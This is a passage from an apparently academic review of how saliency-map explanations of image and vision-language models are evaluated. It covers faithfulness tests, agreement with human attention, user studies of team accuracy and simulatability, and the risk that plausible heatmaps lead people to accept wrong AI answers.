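Supporters of human attention benchmarks can reply that faithfulness tests are unreliable too. On ImageNet photographs, Wang and Wang found that deleting random pixels initially lowered VGG-16's score faster than deleting the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest. Taken literally, this means a random map explains the network better than Grad-CAM does. Random deletion probably lowered the score faster because many scattered holes disturb a network more than one solid hole of the same total area. Scattering the deletions within the area Grad-CAM had marked lowered the score faster than either approach alone, so both the position and the scatter of the holes affect the result.

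Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests rest on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently. In the duck photograph example, this holds only by stipulation. There is still no agreed solution, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

These faults make it harder to say that a particular map is unfaithful, but agreement with people is still not a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, rather than asking whether it is faithful or not, because every explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong for some inputs.

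Agreement with human attention could also have a smaller role as a tie-breaker between maps that are about equally faithful, since the closest match may be the easiest to understand. This is reasonable if the maps differ only in presentation, such as the amount of blur, but risky if they mark different evidence. Suppose the bird classifier gave its full score of 1.0 whenever either the duck or the water was visible. A map marking the duck and a map marking the water would do equally well on an insertion test, because restoring either region would bring back the full score. Choosing the duck map because it looks right would hide the fact that the classifier also labels an empty pond as a duck.

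*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* describes a similar problem with fairness. Researchers have produced explanations that are all highly faithful to a model but differ widely in how fair they make it look.

A mismatch with human attention doesn't necessarily mean that the model or the explanation is wrong. In one of Shen's examples, the question about a photograph is "What type of court is this?" The human map marks the player, while GLIMPSE's map marks the orange surface and the lines, and the model correctly answers that it is a clay tennis court. Another question asks whether some rowers are going forward or backward. The human map marks the boat, GLIMPSE's map marks the oars and the splash, and the model answers correctly. The surface and the oars are arguably better evidence than what people marked, yet both GLIMPSE maps have negative scores for agreement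 with the human maps. These are two selected examples, and they show what the model used only if GLIMPSE is faithful in these cases.

### Changing where a model attends

Researchers can test a map more directly by changing the part of the model it came from. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, did this with Qwen3-VL-8B and six-panel comic strips. The model has 1,152 attention heads, each with its own attention weights. They asked about each panel in turn and scored every head by how much of its attention went to that panel. While the model described a strip, the attention of the 100 highest-scoring heads moved from panel to panel along with the text, much as a person's eyes might.

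This resemblance does not show that the model uses what those heads attend to. Gandikota and Bau therefore forced the 100 heads to attend to one chosen panel and asked a general question about the strip. The answer described that panel 83.1 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent expected by chance. Forcing randomly chosen heads instead did not redirect the answer, and forcing all 1,152 heads made the output nonsensical.

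A heatmap of these 100 heads therefore shows something that controls the model's answer, and this was established without using human attention data. Fewer than a tenth of the model's heads were enough to control which panel it described, which may help explain why a heatmap averaged over all of them can be misleading. The main experiment only distinguishes between six panels, which is much coarser than finding which part of a bird a classifier relies on. Gandikota and Bau also found no comparable set of heads in some other vision-language models.

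## Does agreement with people predict that an explanation is useful?

Researchers measure how useful a saliency map is in three main ways. Human-AI team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with an AI's help, such as when a doctor reads a scan alongside a classifier's label and heatmap. Simulatability is how well people can predict a model's output after seeing its explanations. Error detection is how well people notice that an answer is wrong or that the model relies on a shortcut. The same heatmap can help with one task and not another. For example, a heatmap that highlights a hospital tag on a scan may lead a developer to reject the model, but it doesn't help a doctor find a fracture.

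The evidence mostly suggests that agreement with people does not predict whether an explanation is useful, although people do seem to interpret a heatmap by comparing it with what they would have marked themselves. If agreement did predict usefulness, developers could choose explanation methods by their agreement scores and run fewer user studies.

### Judging whether a label is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, compared agreement scores directly with team accuracy. They asked 320 lay people and 11 machine learning experts to decide whether a ResNet-34 network had labelled photographs correctly. Of the lay people, 161 judged everyday ImageNet photographs and 159 judged photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. The network had labelled a third of the test pictures correctly and a third wrongly.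 The rest were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the network fail.

Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it. One group saw nothing else, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation. Two groups saw heatmaps explaining the network's label, one group's from Grad-CAM and the other's from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest score. Another group saw heatmaps from PoolNet, a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a picture without any information about the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label.

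| What people saw with the label and confidence | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| PoolNet heatmap | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

*Average percentage of correct decisions by lay people. Source: Nguyen and colleagues.*

On everyday photographs, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ reliably, and similar training pictures helped more than Grad-CAM or PoolNet did. On photographs of dogs, people did reliably worse with Extremal Perturbation or similar training pictures than with the confidence score alone.

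Two thirds of these labels were wrong, far more than a user would normally see. To estimate accuracy in ordinary use, the researchers left out the adversarial pictures and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in the full dataset. On everyday photographs, an automatic rule that accepted labels above a confidence threshold was right 80.8 percent of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8 percent of the time, and people who saw heatmaps were right up to 88.8 percent. On dogs, the automatic rule was right 81.1 percent of the time and beat every group except the one shown similar pictures, which scored 82.9 percent.

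PoolNet's heatmaps contain no information about the classifier, yet people did about as well with them as with Grad-CAM's. This is evidence against the idea that heatmaps helped by revealing how the classifier worked. Perhaps any heatmap on the main object makes people inspect that object more carefully. PoolNet users also rejected labels more often, which raises accuracy when most labels are wrong. Because PoolNet learned to mark whole objects, its heatmaps would probably also score well against boxes or outlines drawn by people. A method could therefore pass both an agreement test and a test of team accuracy without explaining anything about the model.

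Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether heatmaps that overlapped more with human-drawn boxes led to better decisions. They used three overlap scores and 150 correctly labelled pictures from each dataset. For Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, the scores correlated with team accuracy at 0.15 to 0.22, accounting for about 2 to 5 percent of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

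Noise probably lowered these figures. Only about two people judged each picture with each kind of explanation, so a picture's measured accuracy was usually 0, 50 or 100 percent. If the true chance of a correct decision averaged 80 percent and varied between pictures with a standard deviation of 20 points, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as about 0.22 with two judgements per picture. Even a correlation of 0.35 would be too weak for choosing a heatmap.

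The correlations also can't show whether well-placed heatmaps help people catch mistakes, because all 150 pictures had correct labels and the right decision was always to accept. They can only show whether such heatmaps encourage people to accept correct labels.

Boxes also differ from gaze maps. A heatmap can score a hit in the pointing game by marking any part of the dog, while an expert's gaze might concentrate on the ears or muzzle that distinguish one breed from another. This experiment therefore doesn't rule out that agreement with gaze could predict team accuracy better than overlap with boxes does.

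The 11 experts worked with everyday photographs. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0 percent of the time, compared with 76.7 percent for the six who used similar training pictures. The groups are very small, but the difference is in the same direction as for lay people. Similar pictures have no highlighted regions to compare with human attention, so an agreement score couldn't have identified the explanation that helped most on this task.

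### Learning to predict a model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested simulatability with 1,150 people. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's outputs and explanations, then predicted its outputs for seven new pictures. The researchers hid the explanations during the test, so people had to learn the model's rule instead of reading the answer off a heatmap.

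The researchers calculated a utility score, U = P(ψₑ(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ₀(x) = f(x)), where f(x) is the model's output for picture x, ψₑ(x) is the prediction of people who trained with explanations, and ψ₀(x) is the prediction of people who trained without them. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. In the last round of one test, people who had trained with Grad-CAM explanations predicted 84.1 percent of the outputs correctly and those who had trained without them predicted 62.9 percent, so the score was 1.34.

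They ran three tests, each with a different model. The first model told huskies from wolves by the background. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart. The third was an ordinary ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. As a control, some participants trained with maps of visual salience, which don't depend on the model.

| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
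|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Visual salience (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

*Utility over all three rounds. Occlusion covers patches of the picture and records how the output changes. Source: Colin and colleagues.*

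Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad reliably helped people predict the husky classifier. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients reliably helped with leaves, and no method helped with foxes.

Heatmaps helped people most with the classifier that used the wrong evidence. To predict its answers, people had to learn that the background mattered, and a heatmap that showed this would presumably have scored badly against human attention. Colin and colleagues did not calculate agreement, so this is an inference from how the model worked. It suggests that a benchmark based on human attention could give low scores to heatmaps when they are most useful.

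A higher deletion score for faithfulness did not predict utility either, and if anything the relation was slightly negative. The heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. The researchers suggest that a heatmap shows where a model found its evidence but not what it found there. If a heatmap marks a fox's ears, a person may agree that the ears matter and still not know whether the model responds to their size, shape or colour. Moving the highlight closer to where people look would not supply that information.

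People can misread heatmaps even when asked only where the evidence lies. In 2018, the researchers who introduced TCAV trained networks on photographs with captions written on them and varied how reliable the captions were, so they knew whether a network relied more on the caption or on the rest of the picture. People shown saliency maps correctly identified the more important of the two 52 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent.

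### Satisfaction, skill and mathematical scores

A method could do well on one kind of evaluation and badly on another. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME using questionnaires, tests of users' skill and mathematical scores. Their 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three pictures with saliency maps. They then estimated how often a ResNet-50 network classified that class correctly and predicted which of six more pictures it would get right.

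| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanations (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimating the network's accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Share of the map's weight inside human boxes | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

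*Source: Kares and colleagues.*

Satisfaction and trust did not differ reliably among the three methods. Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy best, but guided backpropagation had the best result on four of the seven mathematical scores. Grad-CAM also had the smallest share of its weight inside the human boxes, so choosing a method by its agreement with the boxes would have rejected the one that helped people most. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from presentation, because its heatmaps lay on top of the original photograph, while guided backpropagation's heatmaps had no background. Nobody did especially well at predicting single pictures, where guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent.

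Within a single method, however, users' estimates were better when the explanation agreed more with the boxes. When a Grad-CAM map had 10 percentage points more of its weight inside the boxes, users' estimates were about 1.4 points closer to the network's true accuracy. The difference was about 1.8 points for guided backpropagation and was not reliable for LIME. Kares and colleagues therefore consider this kind of score the most promising substitute for testing users, at least for some methods.

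This is evidence for agreement scores, but the study covered only 12 classes. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so it probably makes the relation look more certain than it is. The network may also be more accurate on classes where its heatmaps fall on the object. If participants tended to guess high whatever they saw, their estimates would be closest for those classes even if they had learned nothing from the heatmaps.

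Perhaps agreement matters because people like explanations that resemble their own, and people use an explanation better when they like it. Mohseni and colleagues found that heatmaps closer to human masks got better ratings. The second claim has less support. In Hase and Bansal (2020), *Evaluating Explainable AI*, students with some training in computer science or statistics predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews or estimated people's income from tables of personal data. They did this before and after seeing explanations, and rated the explanations from 1 to 7.

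Hase and Bansal balanced the examples so that participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true label. LIME improved participants' predictions on tabular data by 11 percentage points. The other clear improvement, of 10 points, came from explanations that compared the input with a typical example, but only when participants had to predict how a change to the input would affect the output.

The ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. On film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for tables was similar. A combination of several explanations was among the best rated, but it produced no clear improvement on either kind of data. The ranges are wide enough to include a modest benefit, and Hase and Bansal say they have not shown that ratings and success are unrelated. Still, even if people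 are satisfied with human-like explanations, their satisfaction is at best uncertain evidence that the explanations are useful.

### When the position of the highlights matters

Correlations can't show whether agreement makes heatmaps useful, because heatmaps that agree with people may differ from others in many ways. A more direct test is to move the highlights away from the places people consider relevant and see whether users do worse. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a survey of 68 user studies, reviews several such experiments. Poor placement had surprisingly little effect. In one experiment, people estimated the ages of faces about as accurately with distorted saliency maps as with normal ones.

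Of the 68 studies in the review, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. Among these, 55 percent reported a benefit in at least one condition, 30 percent a negative effect and 70 percent no effect, with some studies counted in more than one group. Benefits were most common when people had to understand the AI, especially when they had to detect a bias, and rare when people had to classify the picture themselves. Saliency maps usually did not help doctors read medical images or sonar experts find mines.

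Müller argues that a saliency map helps when knowing where to look is the hard part of a task. Someone estimating an age from a photograph already knows where the face is, so it makes little difference whether the heatmap marks it accurately. Position matters more when people are searching for something small or learning to tell similar classes apart. Saliency maps helped when teachers used them as feedback to train people to make fine distinctions, such as between similar species. In another experiment, on visual quality control, people performed worse with misplaced highlights than with none, though the highlights were simulated and did not come from a real explanation method.

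Müller also describes an exception to this pattern, a 2019 study by Ray and others in which heatmaps that people rated highly helped them predict a model's answers, while poorly rated ones made their predictions worse. So the quality of a heatmap can matter, but a benchmark that ignores the user's task can't measure how much.

Researchers can also show people only the highlighted regions. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) did this with photographs of lighthouses, dining rooms, deserts and other scenes from the group's earlier comparison of gaze, drawing and Grad-CAM. They blacked out all but the most important 5 percent of each picture, as determined by people's deliberate gaze, people's drawings, Grad-CAM or XRAI. In one experiment, 24 people saw a word such as "desert", then one of these segments, and decided whether they matched. The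 wrong words always named the most similar class, such as "wheat field" for a desert.

| Type of picture | Gaze | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects | 4.0 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Indoor scenes | 6.2 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 16.2 |
| Landscapes | 12.9 | 10.4 | 15.0 | 19.4 |

*Percentage of wrong decisions. Source: Müller and colleagues.*

For images of single objects, people made more than three times as many errors with Grad-CAM's segments as with segments that other people had chosen. For indoor scenes and for landscapes, the number of errors did not differ reliably between the two. Yet in the earlier study, Grad-CAM's most heavily weighted areas overlapped most with people's on images of single objects.

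This is probably because different pictures need different amounts of precision. One patch of sand identifies a desert about as well as another, so two maps can be equally informative even if they barely overlap. A lighthouse is harder to recognise from its base than from its top, so a fairly small shift in the highlighted area can matter a great deal. Explanations with the same agreement score may therefore be useful for one picture and poor for another.

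The researchers also gave the segments to the network that Grad-CAM and XRAI were explaining. For single objects, the correct label was among the network's top five answers for 80 percent of the drawn segments, 50 percent of the XRAI segments, 35 percent of the gaze segments and 30 percent of the Grad-CAM segments. People had found the gaze and drawn segments equally easy to use. Müller and colleagues suggest that the network had difficulty with the gaze segments because they were scattered blobs. Segments that are equally useful to people are therefore not always equally useful to a network.

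Ratings did track performance in this study. When 32 people rated how well each segment showed its class, they gave low ratings to most of the segment types that had caused errors. This is compatible with Hase and Bansal's finding, because people can see whether a patch looks like a lighthouse but not whether an explanation will help them predict a model's behavior.

The study shows only how much information the highlighted regions contain, not whether the heatmaps are useful in practice. It had no condition in which people saw the whole picture, and they would obviously have classified whole pictures better than fragments.

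### Comparing a heatmap with one's own

The best argument for keeping human attention in the evaluation is that people seem to use it when they interpret a heatmap. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people expect an AI to decide as they would, then revise this expectation by comparing its heatmap with the one they would have drawn for each possible label. In simplified form, the probability that a viewer gives to label c is

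P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) · exp[−λ(1 − s_c)]

Here x is the picture and e is the heatmap. P(c | x) is how likely the viewer thought label c was before seeing the heatmap, s_c is the similarity between the heatmap and a human drawing of the evidence for c, and λ sets how quickly belief falls as the two become less alike.

Suppose a photograph shows both a toaster and a quill. Before seeing a heatmap, a viewer thinks there is a 70 percent chance the AI answered "toaster" and a 30 percent chance it answered "quill". The heatmap has a similarity of 0.8 to the drawing for "quill" and 0.2 to the drawing for "toaster". If λ is 3, the heatmap multiplies the odds of "quill" by exp(3 × 0.6), or about 6, and the viewer's estimate for "quill" rises from 30 to 72 percent.

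Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which a ResNet-50 network had misclassified. One group of people saw no explanation and guessed which of two labels the network had chosen. Another group guessed with a heatmap, and others drew the regions they considered important for each label. The theory's predictions for each photograph had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the guesses of people who saw heatmaps. Versions of the theory that compared maps in a less psychologically realistic way predicted the guesses less well.

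This supports the idea that resemblance to human attention affects what people conclude, but their conclusion may be wrong. If the network answered "toaster" and its heatmap resembles the human drawing for "quill", the theory predicts that people will wrongly infer that the network answered "quill". If "quill" is the true label, a benchmark that compares heatmaps only with human attention for the true label would give that heatmap a high score. To help people predict the network's answer, a heatmap has to resemble what they would draw for the label the network chose and differ from what they would draw for the alternatives.

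In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) measured agreement with human attention maps and compared it directly with users' judgements, so their study comes closer to testing gaze agreement than the work on boxes does. The human maps were probably those of Das and colleagues, which record deliberate choices rather than eye movements. Users saw a picture, a question about it and, in one group, a heatmap of the model's attention weights. They then predicted whether the model would answer correctly.

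People were more likely to expect a correct answer from the model when its heatmap matched human attention, but the heatmaps did not make their predictions more accurate. They were right 57.2 percent of the time without heatmaps and 56.9 percent with them. The heatmaps didn't help because they matched human attention about equally well whether the model was right or wrong, with average rank correlations of 0.32 and 0.31.

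High average agreement with people can be the wrong goal. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly. One explanation method has an agreement score of 0.8 on every answer, and another scores 0.5 on right answers and 0.1 on wrong ones. The first has the higher average, 0.8 against 0.3. But if people trust answers whose heatmaps highlight what they would look at themselves, only the second method can help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

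Ray and colleagues based their helpfulness score on this difference. They subtract the average agreement on wrong answers from the average agreement on right ones, then divide by the standard error to get a z-score. Developers could use the score to choose which of a model's many sets of attention weights to display, a choice they usually make by inspecting the heatmaps.

The researchers report correlations above 0.97 between their helpfulness scores and users' accuracy, but these correlations are for averages over groups of questions, not for individual questions. They sampled groups on which users had been more or less accurate, sorted the groups by helpfulness score and averaged within each score range, which removes most of the noise. Some correlation is also expected if people trust well-placed heatmaps, because they will then do well on any group of questions where well-placed heatmaps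 go with right answers. The score describes well how these users judged this model, but the correlation is weaker evidence that the score would identify the best method for new users and models.

They also created error maps, which mark the parts of a picture that may cause the model to fail. A separate network learns to predict whether the model's answer will be wrong, and Grad-CAM then explains that prediction. If an error map and an attention map mark the same place, the user has a reason to doubt the answer even though the model attended to the right thing. Together, the maps improved users' predictions by an expected 30 percent over the baselines. Part of the benefit may come from the failure predictor, which supplies information about correctness that an ordinary heatmap lacks.

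### Simulated users

User studies are expensive, which is one of the main reasons for relying on automatic scores. Another way to avoid the expense is to have a language model take the user's place and predict the explained model's outputs using the explanations. But a language model might use information in an explanation that people overlook, or be unaffected by a highlight that would mislead them. Its success would then show that the explanation contains useful information, but not that a person could use it.

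Yang and colleagues raise a similar concern about earlier attempts to simulate users with neural networks, because nobody knows how well such simulations work for new kinds of explanation. Avoiding tests on people may also save little money when the tests are simple, since Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one explanation method on people at about $50 per scenario.

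## Do human-like explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

A doctor who sees the label "pneumonia" and a heatmap over a cloudy patch of lung has a reason to accept the label. If the heatmap covered the patient's shoulder instead, the doctor would probably hesitate. People also take a sensible reason from another person as a sign that the answer is right. With an AI, this helps only if sensible-looking explanations accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. If they accompany both equally often, they also make people more willing to accept the AI's mistakes.

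### How acceptance affects team accuracy

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Weina Jin, Xiaoxiao Li and Ghassan Hamarneh work out how this affects team accuracy. Suppose the AI is right with probability a and the person working alone is right with probability h. The person accepts the AI's answer with probability p when it is right and q when it is wrong, and otherwise decides alone.

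The team can reach the right answer in two ways. The person may accept a right answer from the AI, which happens with probability ap. Or the person may reject the AI's answer and be right without it. The person rejects right answers with probability a(1 − p) and wrong ones with probability (1 − a)(1 − q), and is then right a fraction h of the time. Team accuracy is therefore

t = ap + h[a(1 − p) + (1 − a)(1 − q)]

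If explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong answers, and acceptance depends only on plausibility, then p equals q. The formula becomes t = pa + (1 − p)h, which is a weighted average of the AI's accuracy and the person's, so t cannot exceed the higher of the two, however plausible the explanations are.

| Right answers accepted (p) | Wrong answers accepted (q) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
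| 80% | 80% | 0.78 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.795 |
| 85% | 80% | 0.79 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.82 |
| 95% | 40% | 0.87 |

*An AI with an accuracy of 0.8 and a person with an accuracy of 0.7.*

The third row shows that accepting right answers slightly more often than wrong ones isn't enough for the team to beat the AI. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the team beats it only if the person corrects more of its errors than they introduce, which means h(1 − a)(1 − q) > a(1 − h)(1 − p). In this example, the person has to reject wrong answers at more than 1.7 times the rate at which they reject right ones. If the AI's accuracy were 0.95, they would have to reject wrong answers at about 8 times that rate. As AI becomes more accurate than its users, explanations have to make it much easier for them to tell its right answers from its wrong ones to be of any help.

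Jin and colleagues are especially concerned about plausible explanations for wrong answers, which they call misleading explanations. In their example, an AI is right 90 percent of the time, and a method that gives more plausible explanations leads doctors to accept its answer in another 5 percent of cases. A tenth of those answers are wrong, so doctors accept wrong answers in an extra 0.5 percent of cases.

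However, the doctors would also have made mistakes on their own. If they are right 80 percent of the time, they would have been wrong in a fifth of those extra cases, or 1 percent of all cases. Accepting the AI's answers halves the errors in those extra cases. A method can therefore produce more misleading explanations and still raise team accuracy, as long as the AI is better than the person. Jin and colleagues point out that a team can at best match the accuracy of the AI working alone this way, so neither the explanation nor the doctor contributes anything.

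### When people know their own weak spots

The formula assumes that a person's acceptance is unrelated to whether that person would have been right. This is often false, because people tend to rely on advice when they are unsure. Suppose the same AI and person make independent errors, and the person accepts the AI's answer in 80 percent of the cases they would have got wrong but only 40 percent of those they would have got right. They then accept 52 percent of the AI's right answers and 52 percent of its wrong ones, so they cannot tell when the AI is wrong. The formula gives a team accuracy of 0.75, but the true figure is 0.84, which is better than either alone, because the person has some idea of when they are wrong themselves.

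Overconfidence has the opposite effect. If the person accepts the AI's answer in 40 percent of the cases they would have got wrong and 80 percent of those they would have got right, team accuracy is 0.68, worse than the person alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a related result for tasks with two possible answers. They assume everyone's stated probabilities are accurate, so predictions made with 70 percent confidence come true 70 percent of the time. Even then, any fixed rule for combining the predictions will sometimes do worse than the least accurate member of the team, unless it essentially always defers to the same member.

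The formula also assumes that the person is as accurate when the AI is wrong as when it is right. But a blurred scan, for example, is likely to be hard for both. If the person is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but only 40 percent of the time when the AI is wrong, team accuracy in the last row of the table falls from 0.87 to 0.84.

People also have opinions about a case before they see any explanation. A doctor who sees clear lungs may reject "pneumonia" whatever the heatmap marks. People can therefore accept right answers more often than wrong ones even when an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Jin and colleagues' simulations agree with their theorem, but they generate the person's answers independently of the AI's and make acceptance depend only on plausibility. They confirm the algebra but don't test whether people behave as the simulations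 assume.

An experiment with people suggests that teams can do better than the theorem implies, but that the doubts it raises about explanations are justified. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested people on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, so people evidently had some way of deciding when to use the AI's answer. Explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, as one would expect if explanations persuade people without helping them spot errors.

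### What the neurosurgeons' ratings show

Jin and colleagues looked for the effect of plausibility in data from an earlier experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded the tumours in 25 brain scans as high or low. For each scan, the surgeon first gave a grade without help, then saw the AI's grade and a heatmap, and then gave a final grade. The surgeons also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement.

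In 649 of the 744 decisions analyzed, the doctor's final grade agreed with the AI's. The explanations had an average plausibility rating of 6.45 in those decisions and 3.82 in the other 95. After adjusting for the difficulty of the scan, Jin and colleagues estimate that a rating above 5 raised the chance of agreement from 77 to 94 percent. They conclude that plausible explanations lead doctors to agree with the AI more often.

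This is weak evidence that plausible heatmaps cause surgeons to agree with the AI. As Jin and colleagues acknowledge, a surgeon whose final grade matches the AI's may have chosen that grade before seeing the AI's. Surgeons were also asked how well the heatmap matched their own judgement, so a surgeon who had already decided that the AI's grade was wrong might have given the heatmap a low rating for that reason. Adjusting for the difficulty of the scan removes neither problem. Because the surgeons recorded a first grade, it would be more informative to look only at scans where that grade differed from the AI's, and check whether surgeons changed their minds more often when they found the heatmap plausible.

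The heatmaps also made little difference to accuracy. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, the surgeons were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 percent with the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant. Plausible heatmaps may have persuaded some surgeons to accept right answers and others to accept wrong ones, or the surgeons may have paid more attention to the grade than to the heatmap.

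### More plausible methods, more misleading maps

Jin and colleagues compared 16 explanation methods to find out whether choosing methods by their plausibility produces more misleading explanations. They applied the methods to five neural networks that graded brain tumours with an average accuracy of about 89 percent and differed only in the random numbers they started from. They measured plausibility as the share of a heatmap's important features that lay inside a human-drawn outline of the tumour.

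An explanation counted as misleading if its plausibility exceeded the probability the network gave to the correct grade by more than 0.75. For example, an explanation is misleading if 90 percent of the important features lie inside the outline but the network gives the correct grade a probability of 10 percent, a difference of 0.8. Across the 16 methods, those with higher average plausibility tended to have a larger share of misleading explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

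Much of this correlation follows from the definition of a misleading explanation. An explanation with a plausibility below 0.75 cannot count as misleading, so a method that rarely marks the tumour will produce few misleading explanations. Every method explained the same predictions, including the same mistakes, so a more plausible method would produce more misleading explanations unless its plausible maps occurred mainly when the network was right. The correlation shows that this tendency was too weak to offset the general rise in plausibility.

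A more direct test would be to compare how plausible each method's explanations are for right and wrong predictions. In earlier work on medical heatmaps, Jin and others found that explanations were no more plausible for correct predictions than for incorrect ones. Ray and colleagues found much the same for questions about photographs. In both settings, users would have been wrong to take a plausible heatmap as a sign of a right answer.

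Jin and colleagues caution that the 16 methods also differed in faithfulness, so unfaithful methods could account for part of the correlation. For example, a method that marked the tumour in every scan, whatever the network used, would be highly plausible and produce many misleading explanations. Five methods with similar faithfulness scores, including LIME, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, showed the same tendency, but five are too few for a statistical test.

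The researchers suggest that faithfulness probably doesn't affect the result, but they base this on their causal diagram, and its conclusion doesn't apply to a comparison of many different maps. A better test would compare the plausibility of methods that are all reasonably faithful to the same model.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand how the AI decided, not to be persuaded that it was right. Designing a system to be plausible serves a different goal from the user's, which is a reason not to reward plausibility for its own sake. They call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

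### Do odd explanations put people on guard?

If people read a sensible heatmap as a sign that the answer is right, they should read an odd one as a warning, which would make faithful explanations useful for catching biased models. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

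The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Of the 457 clinicians, 226 saw AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased.

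With the standard model and its explanations, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points compared with working without AI. With the biased model, it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reliably reduce that drop. This is stronger evidence than the neurosurgeons' ratings because the study chose at random which clinicians saw explanations. It suggests that clinicians can't be relied on to detect a model's bias from its heatmaps.

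The clinicians may have overlooked the heatmaps or not known what a normal one looks like. A highlighted area of a chest X-ray may also seem medically relevant even when the model is using it for a bad reason. The survey used written cases, whereas a clinician treating a patient has more information and more reason to question the AI, but less time to study a heatmap.

The results of Jabbour and colleagues and of Bansal and colleagues also do not show how much the content of an explanation matters. People may trust an answer more when it comes with any explanation, whatever the explanation marks. If so, making explanations less human-like would not prevent people from accepting wrong answers. However, Ray and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that content matters, since people were more likely to expect a right answer when the heatmap matched human attention.

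Researchers can separate the two effects by changing the explanation while keeping the AI's answer the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small test of this kind, with ten cases. The researchers shuffled the items in the AI's explanations so that the reasons no longer matched their contributions to the recommended insulin dose. Experts checked that none of the shuffled items described a rare but plausible situation, and nobody told the clinicians that the explanations were faulty. Comparing how readily clinicians follow the advice with real and shuffled explanations shows whether they use the content to judge it. Researchers could test heatmaps in the same way by showing some users a plausible map and others an odd one for each answer, right or wrong.

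### Overreliance and written explanations

Other research on advice from AI is also mixed. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews experiments and reports that in most of them, explanations were no better than simpler information, such as the AI's accuracy or confidence, at helping a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. In some, explanations increased overreliance, meaning that people trusted the AI even when it was wrong.

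According to the review, explanations may help when they let people verify the answer. A heatmap over a thin fracture line may do this, because a doctor can zoom in and look for the break. A heatmap over half a lung gives the doctor little to check, even if it covers the right half. The lung heatmap could still get a higher agreement score if the doctors whose gaze served as the standard had looked over the whole lung.

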